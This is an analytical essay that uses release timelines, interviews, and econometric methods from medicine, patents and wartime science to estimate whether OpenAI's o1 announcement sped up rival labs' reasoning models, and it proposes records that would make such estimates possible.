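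Jack Rae explains in *Thinking Deeper in Gemini*, a 2025 talk about Google's reasoning models, that earlier chatbots spent a fixed amount of computation before starting a reply. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. Three o1 contributors explained on OpenAI's forum that the model had learned to break hard problems into smaller steps and correct its own errors. OpenAI had shown a way to get better answers without building a larger model. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* notes that each doubling of the computing power o1 used while answering raised its accuracy on the AIME math problems by about the same number of points.

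### The public dates

Many of the methods behind reasoning models like o1 were already public. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek credits o1 with being the first to get this kind of improvement from longer chains of thought. But the paper also lists earlier approaches going back to 2022, including models that grade each step of a solution. OpenAI had published some of that earlier work, so rivals would have had it in the no-announcement case but not in the no-leader case.

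In February 2024 DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper introduced GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm the company later used for R1. In July Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a system trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs that a computer can check. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In August Charlie Snell and three Google DeepMind researchers published *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They found that on some problems a small model with more computing time could beat a model 14 times its size.

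News of OpenAI's work had also leaked. Reuters reported in November 2023 on a project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics, and in July 2024 on a reasoning project called Strawberry.

| Date | Event | Days from o1's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2023 | Press report on Q* | −295 |
| 5 February 2024 | DeepSeekMath paper | −220 |
| 12 July 2024 | Press report on Strawberry | −62 |
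| 25 July 2024 | Google DeepMind announces AlphaProof | −49 |
| 6 August 2024 | Paper by Snell and colleagues | −37 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 | 0 |
| 19 September 2024 | Google DeepMind paper on training models to correct themselves | +7 |
| 16 November 2024 | Moonshot AI launches k0-math | +65 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1-Lite-Preview | +69 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google releases Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | +98 |
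| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and Moonshot reports on Kimi k1.5 | +130 |

Moonshot's lag is 65 days if k0-math counts as a match and 130 days if only Kimi k1.5 does. KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* gives the company's own test results for k0-math. It beat o1-mini (a smaller version of o1) and o1-preview on Chinese school and university entrance exams, but reached only 90% and 83% of o1-mini's score on two harder sets of problems. Kimi k1.5 solved 77.5% of the AIME problems by Moonshot's figures, slightly more than the 74.4% OpenAI had reported for the full o1. Marketing may also have influenced the earlier date, 16 November, which was the first anniversary of Moonshot's chatbot.

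DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's k1.5 show that the order of two announcements can be poor evidence of influence. The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast episode recorded soon afterwards, noted that Moonshot's paper came out a few hours after DeepSeek's. The Decoder introduced k1.5 as another Chinese reasoning model "following DeepSeek-R1's release", which is true, but Moonshot couldn't have trained it in those few hours. The two companies had nonetheless arrived at similar methods. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, both trained their models on examples of long reasoning before applying reinforcement learning, and Moonshot then added a second round to shorten the answers. They may have worked this out separately or from the same published papers. Either way, both had 130 days to respond to o1, so the pair is not an example of two companies discovering reasoning models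 without OpenAI.

### Jack Rae's account of Google

The most detailed testimony from a rival comes from Rae, the first author of the Gopher paper and later the technical lead of Google's work on "thinking", its name for this kind of reasoning. In *Scaling "Thinking"*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz asked him why so many laboratories had produced such similar models at once. Labenz suggested that the idea might have been the obvious next step, or that researchers might have been discussing their work at parties in San Francisco.

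Rae said that Google had been using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers for at least a year, and had released models trained this way before it began work on thinking. It assembled groups to work on thinking in "September, October time". Within about a month of focused work, they had what they considered breakthroughs, and Google released its first thinking model in December. In that answer, Rae doesn't mention o1 or say why Google formed the groups when it did.

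The dates fit well with o1 being the reason Google formed the groups. Google would have formed them within weeks of the announcement and released a model 98 days after it. How much o1 sped Google up would then depend mainly on how long Google would otherwise have waited. For example, if it would have formed the groups in early March 2025 instead of early October 2024, and they had worked at the same speed, o1 saved Google five months.

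Google's own research could also explain these dates. By August 2024 it had AlphaProof and the paper by Snell and colleagues, and Rae told Labenz that his colleagues had also seen early results that made the idea look sensible. With this evidence, a research director could easily have decided in August to form new groups in September. In that case o1 saved Google little or no time, unless the news made the groups larger or their work more urgent.

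The July report on Strawberry is a third possible trigger. If Google's managers reacted to it, they had about two months to reorganise before the announcement. The announcement itself would then have saved little time, even if OpenAI's project had saved a lot.

The timing is some evidence that o1 influenced Google's decision to form the groups. Suppose that, without o1, Google would have formed them at some point in the year from July 2024, with every day equally likely. The chance that it would have done so in the 50 days from 12 September to the end of October is roughly 14%. But the days weren't equally likely, because that summer's research results made autumn a natural time to start. The groups may also have formed before o1 was announced, since "September" includes the 11 days before the announcement.

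Other remarks by Rae make the extreme answers less plausible. He told Labenz that Google faced a low barrier to entry because it was already comfortable with reinforcement learning on language models, so an acceleration of several years is hard to believe. But in his talk he also said that "we weren't really sure this would work", and that the team was amazed when a model began to test and reject its own ideas. In the timing model, news of success helps most when a group has doubts. Rae didn't say when the team had these doubts, though, and some were about how much structure to impose on the reasoning, which OpenAI had not explained.

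He came closest to describing a demonstration effect when he said, speaking generally, that even "very small bits of information" that a model is improving in some way now get noticed quickly, and people then flood into the area. He went straight on to describe what had happened at Google, as if it were an example. A listener could reasonably take this as a hint that outside news mattered, but he didn't say that o1 caused the regrouping.

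Rae also agreed with Labenz's summary that thinking had been a fairly obvious idea that paid off quickly. He said this months after the idea had worked, in an interview that Google's public relations team helped arrange, so both hindsight and his employer's interests favoured that view.

### Moonshot and DeepSeek

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, spoke on a panel about a week after o1 came out, and Geopolitechs published a transcript as *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups*. Yang said that before o1 many people had been researching reinforcement learning without knowing whether it would keep improving as they added computing power, and that o1 had shown this was at least feasible. He also said that Moonshot had "already made some investments in this space".

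Yang claimed an early start, but he also named something important that the field had learned from o1. If Moonshot's managers shared the doubt he described, they may have put more people and chips into the work because of the news. He didn't say how large the earlier investments were. In November he told reporters that Moonshot had worked on reinforcement learning "from early on", according to KrASIA, but by then he was promoting k0-math.

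Yang's statements before o1 are better evidence. In an interview in early 2024, he predicted that by 2025 or 2026 most of the computation behind a model would go into data the model had produced itself. He said such data was relatively easy to generate for mathematics and computer code, and that Moonshot had made some progress on it. This is close to the thinking behind reasoning models, but he didn't describe a model that reasons at length before it answers, and he presented handling very long texts as the company's main goal. In November 2024 he called long texts the first step and mathematical reasoning the second. Moonshot probably would have developed reasoning models eventually, and o1 may have made them a higher priority.

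The other panellists also differed on how new o1 was. Zhu Jun of Shengshu AI said it scaled up what researchers were already doing with reinforcement learning. Jiang Daxin of StepFun thought it opened a new direction, although he pointed out that DeepMind had long used reinforcement learning for narrower tasks such as the board game Go.

The discussion also shows that the announcement had told them little about method. Zhu expected one of the main difficulties to be getting experts to label every step of a model's reasoning. Four months later, Moonshot reported that k1.5 had matched o1 without a model that grades individual steps. A rival who shared Zhu's view may have lost time on labelling that turned out to be unnecessary, so o1 could have encouraged rivals to start sooner without making their work easier.

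DeepSeek's early start is easier to document than Moonshot's, because DeepSeek published its GRPO algorithm seven months before o1. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, a set of teaching slides, nevertheless describes R1 as "a surprisingly fast o1 replication". DeepSeek may have both started early and replicated o1 quickly. It already had the algorithm, but the R1 paper credits OpenAI with the idea of getting better answers from longer reasoning, and doesn't say when DeepSeek began applying GRPO to that idea.

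R1's release date also depended on DeepSeek-V3, the general model that DeepSeek built it on and released on 26 December 2024, 25 days before R1. Labenz mentioned to Rae that DeepSeek had tried similar training on smaller models without success. If R1 needed a base model as strong as V3, it could hardly have appeared much earlier, however quickly DeepSeek responded to o1. Without o1, DeepSeek might have taken longer to build a reasoning model on V3, and the acceleration would be that extra time.

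### The minimum-build-time test

Sometimes dates alone can prove that a rival started early, as the GLM-5 example suggested. Suppose that nobody could build a matching system in less than five months, and that a rival shows one three months after the demonstration. The rival must have begun at least two months before the demonstration:

latest possible start = date of the match − minimum build time

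This doesn't prove that the demonstration saved no time. Suppose the rival had begun two months before the demonstration with three people, who would have needed 14 months and so finished a year after it. After seeing the demonstration, the rival adds 40 people and finishes in three months, nine months sooner than it otherwise would have. The test only rules out the possibility that the rival started from nothing after the news.

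On 19 September 2024, seven days after o1 appeared, Google DeepMind published a paper by Aviral Kumar and colleagues on using reinforcement learning to train versions of Gemini to correct their own mistakes. Nobody could have planned, run and written up that research in a week, so Google was using reinforcement learning to improve this kind of reasoning before OpenAI's announcement. This supports what Rae said later.

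The test is much less helpful for k0-math and R1-Lite-Preview, because reasoning models could be built quickly. By Rae's account, Google released a model between seven and 16 weeks after forming its groups. Moonshot and DeepSeek released their models nine or ten weeks after o1. DeepSeek later reported that its main reinforcement learning runs took about 80 hours for R1 and 198 hours for R1-Zero, an experimental version, which is less than 12 days in total. Most of the work was finding a method that succeeded, and nobody knows the minimum time for that. Both companies could have started their specific projects after 12 September, provided they already had suitable models and training code.

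The minimum build time is also easy to get wrong. The leader's own build time is usually too long, because a follower knows that the project can succeed and may avoid some dead ends. Google's seven to 16 weeks would be too short for a company without Google's year of experience with reinforcement learning. The test also requires a clear definition of the start. R1 started long before o1 if DeepSeek's work on GRPO counts. If only the decision to train a model to reason at length counts, the public record doesn't give the date.

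### The 2025 Olympiad

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind announced the same result on 21 July for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language, unlike AlphaProof the year before.

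Google could not have built such a system in two days, so it must have begun before OpenAI's announcement. Rae's talk, given after Google presented Deep Think in May, is a dated record of that earlier work. He described a mode that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel and said it had reached the 65th percentile of participants on the USA Mathematical Olympiad.

Here there is also enough evidence to say that OpenAI's announcement did not speed Google up at all, which the build-time test alone could not have established. The contest took place on 15 and 16 July. Demis Hassabis said that Google waited to announce its result because the organisers had asked AI companies to let the students have their moment first. If so, Google had its result before OpenAI announced anything, and the announcement can't have helped Google achieve it.

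This figure of zero applies only to OpenAI's announcement on 19 July. By then, Google had known about o1 for ten months, and OpenAI had known about AlphaProof for a year. Either company might have reached a gold-medal score later without the other's earlier work.

The two-day gap is also almost no evidence of how close the companies were. The Olympiad takes place once a year, and its new problems are valuable as a test because no model can have seen them in training. If OpenAI could have reached gold level in April and Google only in early July, they would still have announced their results in the same week. The contest date determined the timing of both announcements, and it would have hidden even a gap of nearly a year.

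### Leaks and a rival's outputs

Leaks make early starts harder to interpret. If a laboratory began work on reasoning in July 2024 because its managers had read about OpenAI's Strawberry project, the build-time test might correctly show that it started before o1, but its model would not be an independent discovery.

The leaks would still have happened in the no-announcement case but not in the no-leader case, so a no-leader estimate has to count OpenAI's influence from November 2023 or earlier. Rivals can't have learned much about method from the early reports. A laboratory with promising experiments of its own may have learned more than one without, because it could guess what OpenAI was doing.

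OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, but researchers trying to replicate the model reported in late 2024 that they had a simple way round this: they gave o1 hard problems through its programming interface, asked for long worked solutions and trained another model on the replies. They also worried that other groups were racing to claim matching results without explaining their methods. A laboratory that copied answers this way could match o1 on a benchmark within weeks and still not know how to train such a model from scratch. Its speed would come from access to o1 rather than from a demonstration effect.

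DeepSeek has at least a partial answer to the suspicion that it copied o1. According to the RLHF Book, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and the model learned to reason in long chains. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages it had used contained some answers written by OpenAI's models. So R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek didn't need o1's reasoning as a template, but it doesn't rule out other influence from OpenAI.

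DeepSeek let anyone read the full reasoning of R1-Lite-Preview from 20 November 2024 and download R1 from 20 January 2025. Laboratories that produced their first reasoning model later in 2025 could therefore learn from DeepSeek as well as OpenAI, so how long they took after o1 is even weaker evidence of what o1 contributed.

### Which records are hardest to reinterpret

People who know how a race ended tend to retell its beginning to fit the outcome, so researchers should prefer records that nobody can easily change or explain away later. The ranking below is a judgment, and a particular record can be more or less reliable than its type's rank suggests.

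| Rank | Record | What is hard to change later | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preprints (papers posted before peer review) | The text and date, since public archives keep old versions | When the work began, and what the company chose not to publish |
| 2 | Patent applications | The filing date and the invention as first described | Whether the company was really building it |
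| 3 | Code histories | The order of many small changes, if independent logs confirm the dates | Which changes belonged to the project |
| 4 | Computing orders | How much money the company committed, and when | What it wanted the chips for |
| 5 | Job moves | When someone changed employer | What they knew, and whether it helped |
| 6 | Memoirs and interviews | That the person made the claim | Whether they remember correctly, and what they left out |

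Preprints come first because outsiders can check them, but they are incomplete. DeepMind, for example, said nothing about Gopher for a year. Patent applications usually stay confidential for 18 months, and their broad wording lets a company claim later that it had foreseen almost anything.

Code histories would be much more informative if companies released them, because they show how the pace of work changed from week to week. They rank third because the owner can alter a private copy, including its dates, so the dates need to be checked against a server log or backup. Chip orders are expensive, so they show commitment, but a company can use the same chips to train a chatbot, a reasoning model or a video generator.

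The most reliable records reveal the least about motives. A preprint can prove that Google was working on self-correction before o1, but only testimony from someone who was there can explain why Google formed its thinking groups that autumn. Such testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest. Yang's remark that o1 had settled an open question is stronger evidence than his claim that Moonshot had already invested, because a founder gains nothing by crediting a competitor.

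The most useful record for estimating acceleration would be how much computing power companies gave each project every week, which they rarely publish. If Google had assigned 1,000 chips to reasoning throughout the summer and 10,000 in the week after o1 was announced on 12 September, the announcement would be the most likely explanation, and the earlier figure would help to estimate how fast the work would have gone without it. If the number had been climbing steadily since July and continued at the same rate after the announcement, o1 probably saved Google very little time.

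## Comparisons that could isolate the effect

Google, Moonshot and DeepSeek all showed reasoning models within a hundred days of o1. They may have been reacting to OpenAI, to research they had all read, or to both, and the dates alone can't distinguish these explanations. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) repeats the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower starts, reacting to the rain and not to one another. To measure how much a leader's news sped up a rival, a researcher needs to compare cases where rivals had access to the same research but different news about the leader.

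### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski calls this the *reflection problem*. His lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. The movements alone don't show whether the image follows the person, the person follows the image, or both respond to something else. Watching more people in front of more mirrors doesn't help without some knowledge of optics.

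Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed that a researcher who sees only how people behave can't tell whether a group's average influences its members without knowing beforehand who belongs to each person's group. Even that knowledge is often not enough. A simplified version of the equation in Manski's 1991 working paper on the problem, applied to laboratories, is:

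a laboratory's effort = (*β* × the group's average effort) + effort due to its own circumstances

Here *β* is the strength of the group's influence. Suppose every laboratory in a group faces the same circumstances and has 100 people working on reasoning models. If *β* is 0, circumstances explain all 100. If *β* is 0.5, circumstances explain 50 and the group's influence explains the other 50, since 50 + (0.5 × 100) = 100. Any value of *β* from 0 to 0.5 fits the data perfectly.

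Knowing that rivals move after the leader doesn't automatically isolate the leader's influence. Manski considers models in which people respond to what their group did earlier, and warns that these solve the problem only if the researcher knows that influence takes the assumed time. If we assume that laboratories respond to a release after three months, we will credit the release with whatever happens three months later, including the effects of a large delivery of chips.

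Manski also recommends using experiments and people's own statements about why they acted. He points out that people can't respond to what their group does if they don't know about it. Periods when a result is still secret are therefore especially useful for estimating what rivals would have done without the news.

### Doctors and a new antibiotic

Researchers have mistaken a shared cause for influence before. *Medical Innovation*, a 1966 book by James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, followed the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline among 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities. It became a classic source for the claim that doctors adopt new drugs because their colleagues have. But neither the book nor the later studies of the same data accounted for advertising. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the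 first year, and also sent salesmen.

Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the advertising pages in three medical magazines and added the counts to a model of each doctor's monthly hazard rate of adopting tetracycline. In the model without advertising, doctors with the greatest exposure to colleagues who had adopted the drug had two to three times the odds of adopting it as doctors with no such exposure. When the model included advertising, the effect of colleagues was no longer statistically significant under any of the four measures they tried.

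This doesn't prove that colleagues had no influence. One of the four estimates still implied odds about 1.7 times as high, though it was uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The advertising figures were the same for every doctor and varied only from month to month, so some of the colleagues' influence could have been credited to advertising if it grew over the same period. Van den Bulte and Lilien accept that they may have missed subtle effects, particularly if advertising told doctors about the drug and colleagues then persuaded them to use it. In the original interviews, only 7% of doctors said colleagues had influenced them first, but 20% said colleagues had influenced them most.

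Published research and a rival's success might affect AI laboratories in two steps. A paper could give a laboratory's researchers the idea for a reasoning model, and o1 could then persuade their managers to pay for it. A statistical model of the laboratory's decision that included both might attribute most of the effect to the paper.

*Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011) found that doctors did influence one another's use of a later drug, even after controlling for marketing. Studies of AI should likewise measure the shared causes first. Cheaper computing could easily be a confounder like Lederle's advertising, since it spreads through the industry over the same months as each new capability.

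### When the law or a war changed the news

Sometimes an outside event changes how soon people hear of each other's work, as the American Inventors Protection Act did for patents. Before the law, the American patent office published an application only when it granted the patent. For applications filed from 29 November 2000, the default became publication 18 months after filing. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, estimate that this made publication about two years earlier on average.

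In *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (2020), Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues examined whether earlier publication stopped people from repeating inventions. They counted how often examiners cited a patent as grounds for objecting to a later application, and compared patents filed in the month before the law took effect with those filed in the month after. Inventions from the two months should have been similar except in how soon others could read about them.

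Across this comparison and two others, they report that the law reduced duplicated claims by 2.9 to 14.3% (the top figure is on a logarithmic scale and converts to 13.3%). As a check, they looked at the roughly 15% of eligible inventors who had asked the patent office to keep their applications secret until grant. They compared these inventors' patents with similar ones from before the law and found no significant change.

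So some inventors who would have repeated a hidden invention avoided it once they could read about it. Publication may have prevented only duplicate patent claims, though, because a lawyer could have read the published application after the duplicate research was done and left out the overlap. Lück and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they saw no fall in research spending. Most of the overlap remained, which isn't surprising, since applications still stayed secret for 18 months and inventors don't read every patent.

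Rivals can also respond to the same news in different ways. Hegde and colleagues found that after the law took effect, similar patents overlapped less, while distant but related ones overlapped more. Close competitors apparently moved away from what others had claimed, while inventors in more distant areas borrowed from it. Lück and colleagues cite Baruffaldi and Simeth's study of the same law, *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion* (2020), as evidence that earlier disclosure leads to more and faster follow-on invention. An AI release could likewise speed up some rivals and divert others.

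The First World War cut off the news far more completely. After 1914, foreign journals arrived very late, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one side. The Allies then boycotted scientists from Germany and its partners for years after the war. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to work from the scientists' own country. Citations to the enemy's prewar work did not fall disproportionately, so scientists were probably unaware of the new results and not just refusing to cite them.

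Research in the two camps then became less similar, judging by paper titles, and output fell. American biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to that of American biologists, who had relied much less on the best research from the other camp. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research as for those who had relied on the top 3 or 5%.

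This makes it hard to assume that a rival without news of a result would reach it only a little later. The rival might work on something else entirely, and reach that result much later or never. But the scientists lost access to methods, measurements and explanations as well as the news that something had succeeded, so the 30% measures the effect of losing much more than a demonstration. It is closer to what would happen if an AI laboratory could no longer read its competitors' papers.

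George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the opposite change, the closer contact between Soviet and American mathematicians after the Soviet Union collapsed. Iaria and colleagues cite Borjas and Doran's 2012 paper as evidence that star scientists can reduce other people's output when the number of journal and faculty places is fixed. Contact brings both knowledge and competition, so a rival's output after a release reflects both. A laboratory that ships fewer models after a competitor's success may have learned nothing from it, or may have learned a great deal but lost customers.

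### Counting arrivals while a result is secret

AI companies often finish a result months before they announce it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Rivals work without the news during that time, so the number that reach the same result gives a direct estimate of *a*, the rate before the news in the timing model. Hill and Stein used a protein archive to study a similar period.

Take ten results, each of which a leader keeps from three rivals for half a year. All the numbers here are invented:

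10 results × 3 rivals × 0.5 years = 15 rival-years

If rivals reach a matching result three times in those periods, the estimated rate is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2 a year. The 90% interval, treating the arrivals as independent, runs from about 0.05 to 0.52. (Strictly, a rival should leave the count once it succeeds. If each of the three succeeded halfway through, the total would be 14.25 rival-years and the rate 0.21.)

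At a rate of 0.2 a year, a rival would take five years on average to reach a result without news of it. If rivals usually match a result six months after an announcement, the announcement saves each of them about four and a half years. The interval for the rate allows savings from about 17 months to nearly 18 years. If the first of the three rivals to succeed would have announced the result itself, the saving falls to a third, or about 18 months on the central estimate. Ten results are enough to reject some extreme claims but too few to estimate the saving to within months. Even with ten times as many results and arrivals, the interval for the rate would be about 0.14 to 0.27.

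The average also hides differences between the rivals. A rate of 0.2 could come from three companies with similar rates, or from one company with a rate of 0.6 and two that would never have tried. Researchers should therefore calculate separate rates for rivals that already had a project and rivals that didn't.

The biggest practical problem is rivals' secrecy. The count needs the date when each rival first had the result internally, and DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year, so a count based on announcements would miss most arrivals. In his lecture, Manski suggests a sensible way to handle such gaps: start with what the data show without any assumptions about the missing part. Ten results and three rivals make 30 pairs. If auditors can't learn the outcome of six pairs and find three arrivals in the rest, the true number is between three and nine, and the rate is between about 0.2 and 0.6,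 before allowing for chance. That range is wide, but it doesn't depend on assuming that the silent companies resemble the others.

Leaders also choose when the secrecy ends. A company that hears a competitor is close may announce early, as OpenAI feared it might have to with GPT-3. The secret period then ends just before the rival would have made the discovery, so counting the discoveries rivals make during such periods understates how common independent discovery is. To limit this bias, researchers could fix the end of each period in advance, or record why the leader announced when it did.

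Leaks, such as the Strawberry report two months before o1, can bias the count the other way. An estimate of what would have happened without the announcement should still include the months after a leak, but an estimate of how often rivals make the same discovery independently should stop counting at the first credible leak.

Finally, the arrivals may not be independent. If all three came within weeks of each other and concerned a single one of the ten results, they probably had a shared cause, such as a new chip. They are then closer to one piece of evidence than three, so the interval of 0.05 to 0.52 is too narrow.

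### Comparing affected work with unaffected work

A method called *difference in differences* uses the change in an unaffected group to estimate what would have happened to the affected group:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

Iaria and colleagues used this reasoning when they compared biochemists with biologists. For AI, one could compare two lines of research in the same laboratory. Suppose that after a rival shows a reasoning model, a laboratory raises the number of chips on its own reasoning project from 1,000 to 3,000. Over the same months, its video project goes from 1,000 to 1,500 because the company has received new hardware. The estimated effect of the news is 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 chips. The timing model, or a good engineer, would then have to estimate how many months the extra chips saved.

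The calculation assumes that, without the news, both projects would have gained the same number of chips. Researchers usually check this by testing whether the two groups changed by similar amounts before the event. The calculation also assumes that the news didn't affect the comparison group, which is unlikely inside one company. If managers moved 500 chips from the video project to the reasoning project, the estimated effect would be 2,500 chips when the reasoning project had gained only 2,000.

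A change can also affect the comparison group in the same direction. Lück and colleagues used this method in one of their three comparisons. Their comparison group was inventions also filed at foreign patent offices, which the American law shouldn't have affected because those offices already published applications after 18 months. But duplication of these inventions fell too, probably because inventors and examiners mostly searched American records. The resulting estimates of only 2.9 to 4.5% therefore understate the full effect.

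Comparing whole laboratories is harder still, because every serious competitor heard about ChatGPT and o1 within hours. The best available comparison is between laboratories that had more and less to learn from the news. A laboratory that had run its own reasoning project for a year should react less than one that had doubted the approach, and the difference between their reactions is some evidence of the news's effect. That difference doesn't measure the full acceleration, because the better-informed laboratory may have reacted too.

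Leaks reduce this design's estimate, because a laboratory that had already reassigned staff to work on reasoning after the Strawberry report would change less after the announcement. Measuring from the leak would capture more of the effect of OpenAI's project, but it would no longer isolate the effect of the announcement.

The releases are also close together. By Epoch AI's count, the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. If a release takes six months to affect what a rival builds, the lead will usually change three or four more times first. The months before any one release also follow several others, so they may already reflect the effects of those earlier releases. A window of a week or two avoids most of this overlap and could show a company moving staff or chips, but few companies could finish a model in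 that time.

### Building a comparison from several groups

When no single group is a good match for the affected group, researchers can combine several. In the *synthetic control* method, they weight the groups so that the combination follows the affected group's past as closely as possible. The gap that opens between the two after the event is the estimated effect.

In this invented example, the figures are chips, in hundreds, assigned to three projects:

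| Project | Six months before | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Video | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Weighted comparison (60% coding, 40% video) | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Reasoning | 14 | 22 | 50 |

The weighted comparison matches the reasoning project exactly before the news, so the estimated effect is 50 − 30 = 20, or 2,000 chips. But two earlier dates are far too few, because with enough projects to choose from, a researcher could match such a short history by luck, and the match would be weak evidence about what came next. A convincing estimate would need a long record, preferably covering earlier jumps in computing supply that affected all the projects.

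To judge whether a gap is unusual, researchers typically repeat the calculation for each unaffected group, as if the event had happened to it. If the comparison includes six laboratories, the affected one has a one in six chance of showing the largest gap by luck. One release therefore can't provide strong statistical evidence when there are only a few leading laboratories to compare, however good the weights are. Using research projects instead of laboratories gives more comparisons, but projects in the same company share chips and managers, so they aren't fully independent tests.

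Synthetic control also needs laboratories that the news of o1 didn't affect. It compares the affected laboratory with a combination of others, and if all of those also sped up after o1, the comparison would hide the effect. An estimate near zero could mean that the news had no effect or that it sped up every laboratory equally.

### Choosing announcement dates by lot

Almost everyone hears about a major release, so it may be easier to vary when rivals hear the news than to find rivals who never hear it. A group of laboratories could agree to do this for minor technical results, announcing a randomly chosen half at once and the other half after six months. Random choice would make the two halves similar on average in difficulty, interest and the number of rivals already working on them.

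Suppose rivals match the half of results announced early an average of nine months after the leader finished them, and the half announced late an average of 12 months after. Announcing six months sooner would then have saved rivals three months on average. Researchers would not need to estimate *a* and *b* or guess what rivals had been planning, but they would have to follow every result long enough to include the slow matches, and count results that nobody ever matched.

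Companies are unlikely to let a lottery set the release dates of their flagship products. Results for minor training techniques may also not apply to a product like ChatGPT, which mainly showed rivals that there was demand. But the experiment could show whether announcements of technical success typically save rivals weeks or years, which is still disputed.

### Why a steady lag doesn't settle it

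Published lags between AI models can't replace these comparisons, because they don't measure how much a demonstration speeds up rivals. For example, Epoch AI finds that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. That figure is useful for predicting when a capability will become widely available.

Like DeepSeek's 69-day lag, a four-month lag doesn't show when the follower would have reached the same result without the leader. As with the mirrors in Manski's example, adding more such lags doesn't help, because each one lacks the same information.

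Changes in the lag are ambiguous too. If leading companies tested their finished models for two months longer before release, the public lag would fall from four months to two, even though the open developers had not sped up. If both groups received better chips and improved at the same pace, the lag could stay the same while everyone moved faster. Lag measurements over time can also mix the effect of news with the effect of distillation.

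### Records that would make the estimates possible

All of these methods require internal records from both the leader and its rivals. Code histories and computing logs already contain some of this information, but companies would have to keep it in a comparable form and protect it from later editing. An outside auditor could hold the records and publish only combined figures, which would reveal much less about any one company's plans.

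| Record | What to write down | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a match | The tests and scores that count, fixed before anyone knows the winner | Whether two laboratories reached the same result |
| Internal results | The date each model first passed those tests | Arrivals during secrecy, and the true lag |
| Weekly effort | Staff and computing power on each project | The pace before and after the news |
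| Knowledge of rivals | When managers first heard a rumour, report or announcement | Whether an arrival was independent |
| Plans and forecasts | The approved budget, expected finish date and chance of success, updated monthly | The counterfactual date |
| Decisions | What changed after a rival's release, and the reasons given that week | The part of the change due to the news |
| Abandoned projects | The date each one stopped, its progress and the reason | Forestalled discoveries |

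The records should start before a release and include projects that fail or stop. If auditors collected them only after a famous success, they would mostly get records from companies that had finished, and those companies would know which dates made them look original. Each month, a laboratory could give the auditor a digital fingerprint of its records. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the contents, but it would let anyone who later saw the records check that nobody had rewritten them.

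Companies can still act strategically when they know a date matters. Lück and colleagues found that Nintendo filed 33 patents in the two months around the start of the disclosure law, 29 of them on the day before it took effect. An AI company might register a vague project early to claim independence, or define a match so loosely that it could say it had got there first. Weekly computing figures are the best protection against this, because a company that assigned three people and almost no chips to a project would have trouble claiming that it was about to finish.
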